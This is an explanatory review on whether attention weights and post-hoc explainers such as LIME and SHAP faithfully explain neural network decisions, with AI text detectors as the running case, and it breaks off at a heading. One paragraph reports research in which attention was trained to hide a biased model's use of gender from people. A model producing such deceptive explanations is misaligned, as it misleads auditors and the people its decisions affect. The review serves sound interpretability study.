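# Reliability of attention weights and post-hoc explainers as explanations of neural network decisions

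## What counts as an explanation of a neural network's decision?

An explanation of a neural network's decision is an account, meant for a person, of why the network produced a particular output for a particular input. A network computes its outputs using millions or billions of numbers set during training, and a person can't read those numbers as reasons. Researchers and companies therefore supply reasons by other means. Two common methods are displaying the network's attention weights, which are numbers it computes for each part of the input while producing the output, and running a second program, called a post-hoc explainer, on the trained network. For text, both methods usually produce a passage with some of its words highlighted.

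Text detectors, models that classify a text as machine-generated or human-written, show similar pictures to people who may have a lot to lose. Pangram, which sells one, highlights phrases such as "complex tapestry" in flagged documents. Masrour (2025), in *Introducing Pangram's AI Phrases*, explained that staff compared large collections of human and AI writing to find word sequences that are far more common in the AI texts. Once the detector has flagged a document, a second scan searches it for those sequences. The detector itself is a large language model that Pangram has trained further for this one task, and it does not take the phrases as direct inputs, according to Masrour, Thai and Emi (2026), in *Seeing in Pangram Space*. Even so, Masrour offered the phrases as a way to understand why Pangram had flagged a text. The company's chief executive, Max Spero, is more guarded and calls the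 classifier a black box in The Decoder's *Pangram CEO says language models give themselves away*. Copyleaks, a competitor, advertises a similar phrase display on its *AI Logic* product page as part of a tool that reveals the "why" behind detection.

### What a reader can take highlighted words to mean

We can safely conclude from such highlights that AI-written texts contain these phrases more often than human-written ones, but not that an AI wrote this essay. St. Petersburg College's *Copyleaks AI Logic, AI Source Match* cautions teaching staff on this point. Suppose a phrase appears in 10% of AI essays and 1% of human ones, and one essay in fifty is AI-written. Among 1,000 essays, about two AI essays and ten human ones will contain the phrase, so without other evidence, an essay containing it has about a five in six chance of being human-written.

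The highlights give no evidence of whether the detector reacted to the phrase, because Pangram's second scan doesn't use the detector's workings. The detector may have reacted to it, since a network trained on many AI texts can easily learn expressions that are common in them.

Even highlights that come from the network, or from tests on it, are ambiguous. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, listed eight claims that a reader might attach to highlighted text, including that it supports the decision, that it was sufficient for the decision, and that it includes everything that informed the decision. They sorted the reasonable claims into two broad readings. The highlighted text is either a summary that the model produced first and then based its decision on, or evidence selected afterwards to support a decision about the whole text.

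*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) distinguishes two claims that a set of highlighted words can stand for. One is that the output depends on those words, and the other is that those words are enough to support it. Either claim can be true when the other is false. For example, a crude detector might flag any text containing "delve" or "tapestry". In an essay that contains both, "delve" is enough for the flag, yet deleting it changes nothing because "tapestry" remains. If the detector required both words instead, deleting "delve" would clear the essay, although "delve" alone would not trigger the flag. A highlight on "delve" therefore can't be judged accurate or inaccurate until someone specifies which claim it stands for.

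### Attention weights and post-hoc explainers

A classifier is a function that takes an input and returns a probability for each of a fixed set of classes. A text detector might return 0.97 for "machine-generated", and the decision depends on whether that number is above or below a threshold the operator chooses, say 0.5. An explanation is local if it covers one output and global if it covers the model's behaviour as a whole. Bibal, Cardon and colleagues (2022) note in *Is Attention Explanation?* that people use attention mainly for local explanations.

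Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, set out how attention works in a typical text classifier. An encoder reads the $T$ words of the text and produces a hidden state $h_t$ for each position $t$, a list of numbers that represents the word in its context. A scoring function $\phi$, which the network learns in training, gives each hidden state a score, in some tasks by comparing it with a query $Q$ such as an encoded question. The softmax function then turns the scores into attention weights:

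$$\alpha_t = \frac{\exp(\phi(h_t, Q))}{\sum_{s=1}^{T} \exp(\phi(h_s, Q))}$$

The weights are positive and add up to 1. Three words with scores of 2, 1 and 0, for example, get weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The network uses the weights to average the hidden states, and a final layer turns that average into the prediction:

$$h_\alpha = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \alpha_t h_t, \qquad \hat{y} = \sigma(\theta \cdot h_\alpha)$$

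$\theta$ denotes learned parameters, and $\sigma$ converts the result into probabilities. In Bibal and colleagues' general form of attention, the network computes scores from a query and a set of keys, then applies the weights to a set of values. In the classifier above, the hidden states are both the keys and the values.

The attention weight $\alpha_t$ multiplies a word's hidden state $h_t$ on the way to the output, which is why people colour in words according to $\alpha_t$. The weight sets only how much of $h_t$ enters the average. It does not determine what $h_t$ contains or how strongly the final layer responds to it, and in many encoders $h_t$ already mixes in information from the surrounding words. Jain and Wallace's conclusion that standard attention weights do not explain predictions set off a long dispute.

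A post-hoc explainer is a procedure run on a trained model to find which parts of an input led to its output. LIME and SHAP, the two that researchers have most often applied to text detectors, alter the input many times, record how the output changes, and give each word an attribution score, a number for its importance. Anchor also alters the input but returns an if-then rule. None of the three requires access to the network's internals, so Schoenegger, Xia and Roth (2024) could run them all on very different detectors in *An Evaluation of Explanation Methods for Black-Box Detectors of Machine-Generated Text*. Some other explainers require access because they compute gradients, the rates at which the output changes with each part of the input.

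Researchers disagree about whether attention is a post-hoc explanation. Kadem and Zheng (2026), in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, classify attention displays as post-hoc because they are only observations of a trained model. They contrast post-hoc methods with inherently interpretable models such as decision trees, whose structure is the explanation, and with mechanistic interpretability, which tries to reverse-engineer the algorithm that a network has learned. Other researchers have treated attention as inherently interpretable. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argue that a claim of inherent interpretability needs the same checks as any other.

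In practice, the most important difference between attention weights and attribution scores is their source. The network computes attention weights as part of making its decision, though their meaning is uncertain. Attribution scores are estimates made by a separate program from outside the network, so they can be inaccurate as well as hard to interpret.

### Kinds of text detector, and graphs

What there is to explain depends on the detector. A fine-tuned detector is a general language model trained further on texts labelled human or machine. Pangram's detector is fine-tuned, as are two of the three that Schoenegger and colleagues examined. Nobody specifies which features such a detector should use, so there is no list to consult for the reasons for its decisions.

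A zero-shot detector needs no labelled examples. It computes a statistic from an existing language model, usually to do with how probable the text is under that model. DetectGPT, the third detector in the study, makes slightly reworded copies $\tilde{x}$ of a text $x$ and compares probabilities:

$$d(x) = \log p(x) - \text{average of } \log p(\tilde{x})$$

A large $d(x)$ suggests that a machine wrote the text, because a language model tends to assign higher probability to its own output than to slight variations of it. The rule is simple, but a neural network computes the probabilities, so someone who knows the rule still does not know which words made $d(x)$ large.

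Graph-based detectors turn the text into a graph, a set of nodes with edges between some of them. The nodes might be words or sentences, and the edges might link neighbours or grammatically related words. A graph neural network (GNN) then classifies the graph by message passing. In each layer, every node combines the current vectors of the nodes it shares an edge with and uses the result to update its own vector.

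$$h_v^{(k+1)} = U\Big(h_v^{(k)},\ \sum_{u \in N(v)} M\big(h_u^{(k)}\big)\Big)$$

In this formula $N(v)$ is the set of neighbours of node $v$, and $M$ and $U$ are learned functions. After three layers, a node's vector reflects everything within three steps of it. The network can classify single nodes from their vectors, or pool the vectors of all nodes to classify the whole graph, as a text detector would. An explanation of a GNN's output can therefore include connections as well as words. Graph explainers typically present a small set of nodes and edges, called the explanation subgraph, as the basis for the decision.

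### Faithfulness, plausibility and stability

An explanation is faithful to the degree that it reflects what the model's output depended on, and plausible to the degree that it convinces a human reader, whether or not it is faithful. Much later work takes this distinction from *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, where Jacovi and Goldberg describe faithfulness as accuracy about the model's "true reasoning process".

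There is no standard account of what a network's reasoning process is, or of how to compare two of them. Some recent definitions of faithfulness refer only to the model's behaviour. Shanklin and colleagues, for example, call an explanation faithful to the extent that it accurately reflects the model's behaviour for a particular input. But if two networks give the same output for every input and compute it differently, one explanation could be right about the behaviour of both and about the internals of only one. Jacovi and Goldberg showed that many tests ignore this possibility by assuming that models with the same predictions must reason in the same way. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) points out that researchers cannot observe the decision process directly, so they assess faithfulness through proxies, whose results vary with the task and the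 model.

Jacovi and Goldberg also argued for treating faithfulness as a matter of degree rather than as yes or no. An explanation is far simpler than the network it describes, so it loses information, and there will always be inputs on which it doesn't match the network's behavior. They would rather measure how faithful a method is for a given model, task or group of inputs, and whether that is enough for the intended use.

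Their other paper of that year contains a good example of a plausible but unfaithful explanation. A classifier receives an invented film review: "Interesting movie about the history of Iran, only disappointed that it's so short." It wrongly rates the review as negative and highlights "disappointed". Most readers would assume that it had simply misinterpreted that word. In the example, though, the classifier has learned to associate "Iran" with negative reviews, and replacing "Iran" with "Hawaii" makes the prediction positive. The classifier has two parts, a selector that picks out words and a predictor that receives only those words. The selector in effect determines the answer from "Iran" but passes on "disappointed", which looks like a more legitimate reason for a negative rating. The highlight still meets the accepted standard of faithfulness for such models, because "disappointed" is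 provably the only word that the predictor receives.

Jacovi and Goldberg then checked whether real models of this design could encode decisions in their highlights. They trained a separate network to predict a model's decision from the pattern of highlighted positions alone, without the words. On IMDB film reviews, where chance is 50%, it was right 69% of the time for one published model and 54% for another. Jacovi and Goldberg acknowledge that this does not prove that the predictors used the pattern, but nothing in the design prevents them from using it.

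Stability is the degree to which an explanation stays the same when someone re-runs the explainer on the same input, or changes the input slightly without changing the decision. Schoenegger and colleagues call stability under re-runs consistency and stability under small edits continuity. An explainer that draws random samples can be inconsistent. If neither the explainer nor the model has any randomness, the explainer is always consistent, but it may still have poor continuity.

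Perfect stability is also cheap. An explainer that always highlights the first word gives the same answer on every run and after every small edit, and it would give that answer for any model at all. Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, put the point formally. They define the sensitivity of an explanation $\Phi$ of a model $f$ as the largest change in it within a distance $r$ of the input $x$:

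$$\max_{\|y - x\| \le r} \|\Phi(f, y) - \Phi(f, x)\|$$

A constant explanation gets the best possible score, zero, but has been called "vacuous". Real methods can come close to this. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) cites 2018 work by Adebayo and colleagues on explanation methods whose output stays the same after someone replaces the model's weights with random ones. Such methods cannot be showing what the model learned.

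Some instability, however, is warranted. A small edit can change the grounds for a decision without changing the decision, and a faithful explanation must then change too. Schoenegger and colleagues raise this complication about their own continuity test. Still, I would be wrong to dismiss stability for this reason.

Yeh and colleagues found that moderate smoothing, which averages the explanations of many nearby inputs, made explanations more stable and more faithful in most of the cases they tried.

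### Relied on, right, or helpful

A faithful explanation identifies only what the model relied on. People who ask for explanations often want to know whether the model is right, or whether the explanation will help them do something.

Developers mostly want to know what the model relied on. They worry about shortcuts, which are features that correlate with the right answer in the training data but fail elsewhere. Google Research's *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* recommends checking for them before deployment, and warns that different explainers can rank the same words very differently. For this purpose, a faithful explanation is more useful than a pleasing one. However, *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) cautions that higher fidelity would not establish that a model relies on the intended evidence. In its experiments with controlled shortcuts, one way of training a classifier could make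 it more robust against the shortcut while its explanations became less faithful.

Auditors need faithful explanations to detect discrimination. When a US lender refuses credit, the law requires a notice with the principal reasons, and the official interpretation of the rules requires that these "accurately describe the factors actually considered". Shanklin and colleagues explain that part of the notice's purpose is to discourage discrimination. A lender with an unfaithful explainer could state a harmless reason when a protected characteristic had decided the case. The notice is also supposed to help applicants correct errors and improve their next application. Faithfulness alone does not ensure this, because an accurate reason such as "short credit history" may leave the applicant with nothing to do but wait.

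An explanation can also help users without being faithful to the model. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is correct and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would trust the sensible-looking highlights, distrust the odd ones, and make better decisions, even though the highlights are unrelated to how the model reached its output. Better user performance is therefore not evidence of faithfulness. Agreement with words that human annotators marked as important is not evidence either, because an explainer must also account for the model's mistakes.

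People affected by a model's decision usually most want to know whether the model is right. Tan and Cheong, in *Fuss over AI detectors in university assessments is unnecessary*, recount the case of a student at Adelphi University in New York. The detector Turnitin rated his essay "100 per cent" AI-generated, while two other detectors rated it entirely human-written. In January 2026 a New York court annulled the university's finding, citing problems with its basis and with the appeal process. A faithful explanation of Turnitin's score could have shown which parts of the essay raised the score, but not who wrote them.

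It might still have given the student something to dispute. Jacovi and Goldberg list dispute among the main uses of highlights, since a person can object that the model ignored something important or that the highlighted words do not support the outcome. Such an objection has force only if the highlights are faithful. If they come from a separate phrase list, as Pangram's do, the student would be contesting words that may have played no part in the verdict.

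## Do attention weights show which words decided a prediction?

Three sets of experiments from 2019 suggest that attention weights are at best a rough guide to which words decided a prediction. Jain and Wallace found that the weights often disagreed with other measures of a word's importance and that very different weights could give the same output. Serrano and Smith, in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, removed weights from trained networks and came to a similar conclusion. Wiegreffe and Pinter, in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted part of this evidence but argued that the rest proved much less than it seemed.

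The dispute was mainly about recurrent neural networks, which were commonly used for text before transformers replaced them. Most of these networks had a single attention layer just before the output. Transformers have many attention layers, so the 2019 results don't automatically apply to them. *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (2026) still describes the question as contested.

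### What Jain and Wallace tested

A recurrent network processes a text one word at a time, updating a list of numbers after each word. Jain and Wallace mainly used a bidirectional LSTM (BiLSTM), which processes the text once forwards and once backwards and joins the two lists at each word to form the hidden state $h_t$. Each hidden state therefore corresponds to one word but can contain information about any word in the text. In "a truly terrible film", the hidden state at "film" can record that "terrible" came before it.

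For comparison, they also trained a much simpler model they call the "average" encoder, in which each hidden state depends only on its own word.

The tasks included rating the sentiment of short film-review sentences (the SST dataset) and full IMDB reviews, telling hockey posts from baseball posts (20 Newsgroups), and telling world news from business news (AG News). Two medical tasks, recognising diabetes and telling chronic from acute anemia, used hospital discharge summaries of around 2,000 words. Other tasks included answering questions and judging whether one sentence follows from another.

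Jain and Wallace reasoned that if attention weights explain predictions, the weights should agree with other measures of which words matter, and moving the weight to different words should change the prediction.

### Agreement with other measures of importance

Jain and Wallace compared attention weights with two measures of a word's effect on the output. The gradient measure is how fast the output changes when the word's input changes slightly and the attention weights are held constant. The leave-one-out measure is how much the output changes when the word is deleted and the model is run again.

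Each measure ranks the words of a text, and Kendall's $\tau$ expresses how well two rankings agree. Take every pair of words, and let $C$ be the number of pairs that both rankings put in the same order and $D$ the number they put in opposite orders. Ignoring ties,

$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{C + D}$$

Identical rankings have a $\tau$ of 1, and unrelated rankings have a $\tau$ of about 0. A value of 0.4 means that the rankings put 70% of pairs in the same order, and 0.1 means 55%, which is close to the 50% expected by chance.

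| Dataset | BiLSTM, attention and gradient | BiLSTM, attention and leave-one-out | Average encoder, attention and gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST | 0.38–0.40 | 0.33–0.34 | 0.69 |
| 20 Newsgroups | 0.08–0.13 | 0.05–0.14 | 0.65–0.66 |
| Anemia | 0.42–0.43 | 0.42–0.44 | 0.81 |

The ranges cover the two classes in each dataset, and the values are means from the final version of the paper. The conference version by Jain and Wallace has somewhat different values, such as 0.21 instead of 0.13 for the gradient comparison on hockey posts, but shows the same overall pattern. On Anemia the correlation was statistically significant in every document, mostly because the documents are long. With 2,000 words to rank, even a weak correlation is easy to detect.

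When each hidden state depends on only one word (right-hand column), attention agrees with the gradient fairly well. Agreement drops when the encoder mixes words together before the attention layer weights them. Jain and Wallace hypothesize that this happens because the BiLSTM computes attention over these mixed states, while a heatmap shows the weights as if they applied to the original words.

One objection is that most words in a long document hardly matter, so their order in any ranking is close to arbitrary, which lowers $\tau$. Jain and Wallace acknowledge this but reply that it should lower the agreement between the gradient and leave-one-out just as much, yet those two agreed with each other considerably better than either did with attention (by 0.2 to 0.25 on average). They also concede that attention might agree with the other measures on the few most important words, the ones a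 reader of a heatmap looks at, and Kendall's $\tau$ over the whole text can't rule this out.

Wiegreffe and Pinter found these experiments convincing, but later researchers contested them. According to Bibal and colleagues, Neely and colleagues compared attention with five other explanation methods, including LIME, and found that all of them agreed only slightly with one another. Neely and colleagues concluded that agreement between methods should not be a criterion for judging explanations. If two methods disagree, at least one ranking is a poor account of what the model relied on, but the disagreement doesn't show which one. Jain and Wallace had already said that they did not regard gradients or leave-one-out as ground truth.

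### Different weights, same output

In their other experiments, Jain and Wallace changed the attention weights directly. They kept a trained network's hidden states fixed and, for each text, shuffled the weights among the words 100 times and recorded the median change in the output. For two-class tasks, they measured this change as the difference in predicted probability.

"Attention is not Explanation" (Jain and Wallace, 2019) gives the example of a negative film review that ends by calling the film "a waste of time". The network gave the review a 0.01 probability of being positive, and "waste" stood out in the attention heatmap. Shuffling the weights among the words changed that probability by a median of 0.006. Across the paper's datasets, shuffling also made little difference for many texts in which one word had a large weight.

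They then searched for the most different weights they could find that kept the output almost the same. In simplified form, the search for new weights $\tilde{\alpha}$ was:

$$\text{maximise } \mathrm{JSD}(\tilde{\alpha}, \alpha) \quad \text{subject to} \quad |\hat{y}(\tilde{\alpha}) - \hat{y}(\alpha)| \le \epsilon$$

The Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD) measures how different two sets of weights are. It is 0 when they are identical and about 0.69 when they put weight on none of the same words. The tolerance $\epsilon$ was 0.01 for classification and 0.05 for question answering. The search often found weights almost as far from the originals as possible. For the review above, it found weights that emphasised "was" instead of "waste" and left the prediction at 0.01. Jain and Wallace argue that the two words cannot both be responsible for the output.

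The main exception was the Diabetes task. When the network had classified a patient as diabetic, changing the attention weights did change the output. Jain and Wallace suspect that a few words in these records are almost conclusive evidence, so the predicted probability of diabetes drops when those words lose their weight.

### A two-word example

Suppose that a text has two words, that each hidden state is a single number (1.0 for the first word and 0.9 for the second), and that the output is $\sigma(4h_\alpha)$, where $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function. With attention weights of 0.9 and 0.1,

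$$h_\alpha = 0.9 \times 1.0 + 0.1 \times 0.9 = 0.99, \qquad \hat{y} = \sigma(3.96) \approx 0.981$$

Now reverse the weights:

$$h_\alpha = 0.1 \times 1.0 + 0.9 \times 0.9 = 0.91, \qquad \hat{y} = \sigma(3.64) \approx 0.974$$

The heatmap now highlights the other word, but the prediction has moved by only 0.007, which is within Jain and Wallace's tolerance. No other weights would change the prediction much more, because the average must lie between 0.9 and 1.0, which keeps the output between 0.973 and 0.982.

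This proves that a word can have a high weight that the prediction doesn't depend on. The two hidden states push the output in the same direction by nearly the same amount, so it hardly matters how the network divides the weight between them. The sigmoid also makes the change smaller, because its curve is almost flat near 1. The same drop of 0.32 in its input would lower a prediction from 0.5 to 0.42.

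Attention weights can still affect a prediction. If the second hidden state in the example were −1.0, reversing the weights would move the prediction from 0.961 to 0.039. The Diabetes task is probably closer to this case, because a few words seem to carry the positive evidence.

A weight of 0.1 on the first word also doesn't prove that the word was unimportant. A recurrent encoder might have produced the 0.9 at the second position by carrying over information from the first word. Deleting the first word could then change both hidden states and the decision. The same weights could also occur if the two words were independent evidence for the same answer, in which case deleting either one would have little effect on the decision.

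Finally, the example assumes that someone can set the weights by hand. A real network computes its weights from the text, and it might never compute 0.1 and 0.9 for this text. Wiegreffe and Pinter based much of their reply on this point.

### Removing weights until the decision changes

Serrano and Smith tested only whether attention weights rank hidden states by their importance to the output. This test is easier to pass because it sets aside the problem that hidden states mix information from several words.

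Serrano and Smith trained models to sort Yahoo questions into ten topics and to predict the ratings of IMDB, Amazon and Yelp reviews. Some models applied attention to every word. Others combined words into sentences and then applied a second attention layer to the sentences, and in these models they tested only that final layer. Some models had recurrent encoders, some had convolutional encoders, which mix each word only with its near neighbours, and some had no encoder.

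To remove a hidden state, Serrano and Smith set its weight to zero, scaled up the remaining weights so they added up to 1 again, and reran the final layer. Without the rescaling, the average would shrink towards zero, and the final layer would receive values unlike any in its training.

Tests that removed one state at a time gave attention moderate support. Removing the state with the highest weight nearly always changed the output more than removing a random one, and when it didn't, the two weights were usually close. But the difference in effect was often tiny, even when the weights differed by 0.4. In the recurrent sentence-level models, neither removal changed the decision in about 84% to 90% of documents, depending on the dataset. Serrano and Smith found this surprising because these models typically average over ten or fewer sentences. They think repetition is part of the reason, since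 a question about sport may mention sport in several sentences, any of which would be enough to classify it.

They then removed states cumulatively, starting with the highest weight, until the decision changed. A good ranking should need few removals. They compared attention with three alternatives:

- a random order
- the gradient of the decision with respect to each attention weight
- that gradient multiplied by the weight.

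Ranking by attention often took fewer removals to change the decision than a random order, but it did clearly worse than ranking by gradient. In ten of the sixteen models with an encoder, the gradient ranking needed fewer removals than the attention ranking for more than half of the test documents. In all sixteen, the documents on which the gradient ranking did better outnumbered those on which the attention ranking did better by at least 1.6 to 1. None of these rankings is guaranteed to produce the smallest set of removals that changes the decision, but whenever the gradient ranking produced a smaller set than the attention ranking, the attention ranking had missed the smallest one.

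In 14 of the 24 models, removing only the state ranked highest by attention changed the decision more often than removing only the state ranked highest by the gradient. The gradient's advantage must therefore come from documents that need several removals before the decision changes.

Under every ranking, the recurrent models' decisions changed only after a surprising number of removals. In some cases the typical document kept its classification until almost every hidden state was gone, even though the texts had hundreds of words and the tasks had at least five classes. Even an accurate explanation would be of little help if it listed hundreds of words. Decisions changed much sooner in the convolutional word-level models, and sooner still in the models without an encoder, where attention generally did as well as the gradient or better. Like Jain and Wallace's results with an average encoder,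 this suggests that recurrent encoders spread the evidence from a few words over many positions.

Some later summaries make Serrano and Smith's results sound more dramatic than they were. Kadem and Zheng write that removing low-attention tokens sometimes caused catastrophic failures. But Serrano and Smith removed attention weights on hidden states, not words from the text. When they removed one weight at a time, a lower weight sometimes mattered more than the highest one, but in most of those cases the two weights were nearly equal and the effects were small.

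### Wiegreffe and Pinter's objections

Wiegreffe and Pinter argued that attention weights depend on the rest of the network, because training adjusts the scoring function that produces them together with the encoder and the final layer. Jain and Wallace removed this dependence when they inserted their own weights. They showed that the final layer could make nearly the same prediction with other weights, but not that any trained network would produce those weights.

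The search for alternative weights was also loosely constrained. The average IMDB review in these experiments has 179 words and so 179 weights. The weights must add up to 1, so 178 of them can vary independently, and keeping a two-class model's output constant adds only one more equation. It would be surprising if no other weights gave the same output. Jain and Wallace also searched separately for each text, without requiring the new weights to follow any consistent rule.

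They also objected that people offer attention as one explanation of a prediction, not the only one. Another explanation that fits the same output does not make the first one false.

How strongly the existence of alternative attention weights counts against attention as an explanation depends on what the explanation is for. If it only has to be plausible, several explanations can coexist, and the way to test them is to ask people. Jain and Wallace wanted explanations to be faithful, meaning that they show how the model reached its prediction. Wiegreffe and Pinter accept that exclusivity, the requirement that a prediction have only one explanation, is well defined under this stricter standard. They also accept that attention would not reveal how a model's inputs led to its outputs if the same model could produce many different sets of weights for the same prediction.

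Jain replied at the time, and he and Wiegreffe later discussed their exchange in a joint talk, *Is "Attention = Explanation"?* (2023). Jain agreed that a prediction can have several valid causes, but asked whether attention shows which one the model used. He also agreed that researchers should study the whole attention model, but asked why, in that case, they show heatmaps for a handful of examples. Both questions seem fair, since a heatmap shows only the model's attention weights.

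### Four tests of whether attention is meaningful

Wiegreffe and Pinter proposed four tests and ran them on the two-class tasks with the same kind of LSTM. They measured performance by F1, a score from 0 to 1 that is high only if the model finds most of the true cases with few false alarms.

#### Uniform weights

They first trained models that had to give every hidden state the same weight. If such a model does as well as one with learned attention, the attention layer contributes little and is of little use as an explanation. On AG News, F1 was 0.964 with learned attention and 0.960 with uniform weights. On 20 Newsgroups it was 0.942 and 0.934, and on SST 0.831 and 0.822. The gap was larger on IMDB (0.902 and 0.879), Anemia (0.938 and 0.899) and especially Diabetes (0.775 and 0.706).

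Wiegreffe and Pinter dropped the two news datasets from the rest of their study, remarking that "attention is not explanation if you don't need it". This removes some of Jain and Wallace's most striking evidence, since 20 Newsgroups was among the datasets with the lowest correlations. The remark also fits the exception in Jain and Wallace's results, since changing the weights had the expected effect on Diabetes, the task on which learned attention helped most.

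#### Random seeds

Training starts from random numbers, so two runs on the same data produce different networks. Wiegreffe and Pinter trained the same model from eight random seeds to see how much attention weights differ between ordinary runs. Without this baseline, nobody can tell whether the alternative weights that Jain and Wallace found differ more than those from ordinary retraining.

On SST, the attention weights were surprisingly similar across random seeds. On Diabetes, they already varied widely across seeds for patients without the diagnosis, which makes Jain and Wallace's alternative weights for those patients weaker evidence against attention. But if retraining a model gives similar predictions and a different heatmap, the heatmap reflects one training run and reveals little about the task.

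#### Attention weights as a guide for a simpler model

For their third test, Wiegreffe and Pinter built a simple network, a multilayer perceptron (MLP), that processes each word with no information about its neighbours. It then averages the results using weights that the researchers supply. The test checks whether the LSTM's attention weights help this simpler model more than other weights do. The table gives F1 scores.

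| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anemia | SST | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the MLP itself | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Taken from the LSTM's attention | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Taken from an adversary (see below) | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

On all four datasets, the MLP performed better with the LSTM's weights than with uniform weights or weights it learned itself. On Diabetes, it scored 0.753 with the LSTM's weights, higher than an LSTM with uniform attention (0.706). Wiegreffe and Pinter conclude that attention weights are not arbitrary and capture some measure of a word's importance that is useful outside the model that produced them.

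This is good evidence that the weights contain information about the task, but weaker evidence that they are faithful, because a word can be useful to an MLP even if the LSTM didn't rely on it. The LSTM also computes its weights after processing the whole text, so they may carry information about context that the MLP could not get by itself. Jacovi and Goldberg showed that this kind of leak is possible with an experiment in which a network could partly predict a model's decision from the positions of the model's highlights.

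#### An adversary trained as a whole

The last test repairs the main fault that Wiegreffe and Pinter saw in the original search. They didn't edit the weights of one text at a time. They trained a complete second network to imitate the predictions of the first while using different attention weights. For each text, training minimised

$$\mathrm{TVD}(\hat{y}_a, \hat{y}_b) - \lambda\, \mathrm{KL}(\alpha_a \,\|\, \alpha_b)$$

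Here $a$ is the adversary and $b$ the original network. TVD is the difference between their predictions, KL (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures the difference between their attention weights, and $\lambda$ sets how strongly the objective rewards that difference in weights. A single set of parameters now has to work for every text.

An adversarial network can perform about as well as the original with very different attention weights. On IMDB, one adversary's weights had an average Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD) of 0.615 from the original weights, close to the maximum of about 0.69. Its F1 was 0.905, compared with 0.902 for the original network. On SST, the weights could also change greatly with almost no loss in F1. This was harder on Diabetes, where an adversary with a JSD of 0.409 kept the original F1 of 0.775, but F1 fell to 0.690 at a JSD of 0.646.

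Wiegreffe and Pinter accept that most of these results support the claim that attention is easy to manipulate, but they found that Jain and Wallace's method had considerably exaggerated the effect. On a review praising "brilliant and moving performances", Jain and Wallace's search put all the weight on one arbitrary word, while the trained adversary still gave several words weights above 0.1. In their 2023 talk, Jain and Wiegreffe noted that the same results can also be read less favourably to attention, because the differences in prediction are small and changing the random seed alone already produces a lot of variation.

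The last row of the table shows that the MLP performed badly with the adversaries' weights on three of the four datasets. Wiegreffe and Pinter take this as a sign that those weights are not as good explanations as the original ones. The Diabetes score of 0.503 is weaker evidence, because that adversary's own F1 had dropped to 0.690. IMDB gives a cleaner comparison, because the adversary there classified reviews as well as the original network did. The MLP still scored only 0.700 with the adversary's weights, compared with 0.905 with the original weights. The original weights were evidently high on words that are informative by themselves. The adversary must have obtained the same information in some other way, presumably through hidden states that mix many words.

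Neither group's search directly tests whether the original attention weights are faithful. Jain and Wallace keep the original network but give it weights it would not have computed. Wiegreffe and Pinter's adversary is a different network that computes its own weights. It may depend on different words from the original, so both networks' heatmaps could be accurate.

Some evidence suggests that the result depends on the task. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) reports that attempts to extend the trained adversary to question answering and inference between sentences failed to produce different attention weights. This doesn't prove that no such weights exist, but Wiegreffe and Pinter had noticed something similar in Jain and Wallace's results, where shuffling the attention weights had much more effect on questions about CNN news articles.

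### What survives of each side

Jain and Wallace's warning about heatmaps has held up. A high attention weight alone doesn't show that a recurrent network made its prediction because of that word. Wiegreffe and Pinter likewise write that their own adversaries should give pause to anyone looking for the one true, faithful account of a prediction. In later work that Bibal and colleagues review, Mohankumar and colleagues repeated the shuffling test on LSTMs and again found little change in the output. They then trained LSTMs to keep their hidden states more distinct from one another, and the attention weights became more faithful, which helps to explain the shuffling result. The two-word example would lead one to expect this, since moving weight between values as close as 1.0 and 0.9 can't change the output much.

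Attention weights can also be deliberately misused. In *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2020) showed that the weights can be made to understate how much a model relies on certain words. People who saw such weights wrongly believed that a biased model was not using gender.

The broader claim in Jain and Wallace's title has less support. Bibal and colleagues cite later critics who agree with Wiegreffe and Pinter that a network with hand-edited attention weights is no longer a trained model, so its behaviour shows little about the original. They also report that Vashishth and colleagues found attention did not explain the model's reasoning when the input was a single text, as in sentiment classification. When the model had to relate two texts, as in translation or inference, altering the attention weights made performance much worse, and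 attention agreed with other measures of importance. Most of the 2019 experiments used single texts, so they may have tested attention where it is least informative.

This makes recurrent attention a doubtful way to explain a text detector, which also classifies a single text. Anyone using it for that purpose would at least have to show that the detector does worse with uniform weights, that its heatmaps stay similar across random seeds, and that its hidden states still correspond to their own words. Even then, the weights would need a separate check for faithfulness, and Bibal and colleagues consider how to do that an open question. Some researchers prefer to replace attention with methods designed to measure importance.

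By 2023, Jain and Wiegreffe, who had been on opposing sides, agreed that attention in LSTMs can be a faithful explanation under certain conditions, depending on the dataset and model, and that there is "no one-size-fits-all answer". They also thought that attention was no longer very useful for explaining single decisions, partly because researchers had moved on to harder tasks.

People still use attention weights to explain predictions. *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* (2025) presents a model that predicts which laws apply to a legal case, and uses the model's attention scores over sentences to explain its predictions. The paper cites the argument that an explanation need not be the only possible one. It also removes the highest-scoring sentences and checks whether the predictions change.

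## Can attention be read as an explanation in transformers?

Attention weights are harder to interpret in a transformer than in the recurrent networks of the 2019 experiments. Most of those networks computed one set of weights per text. BERT, a transformer that many text classifiers build on, has 144 attention heads, and each head computes a weight for every pair of positions. A text of 512 tokens (words or pieces of words) therefore has almost 38 million weights. Drawing a heatmap over the words requires reducing these to one number per word, and the simplest methods can mislead. Some corrections help, especially multiplying the weights by gradients. But when researchers intervene on a network to check an attention pattern, they often find that the pattern has little to do with the outcome.

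### What stacking changes

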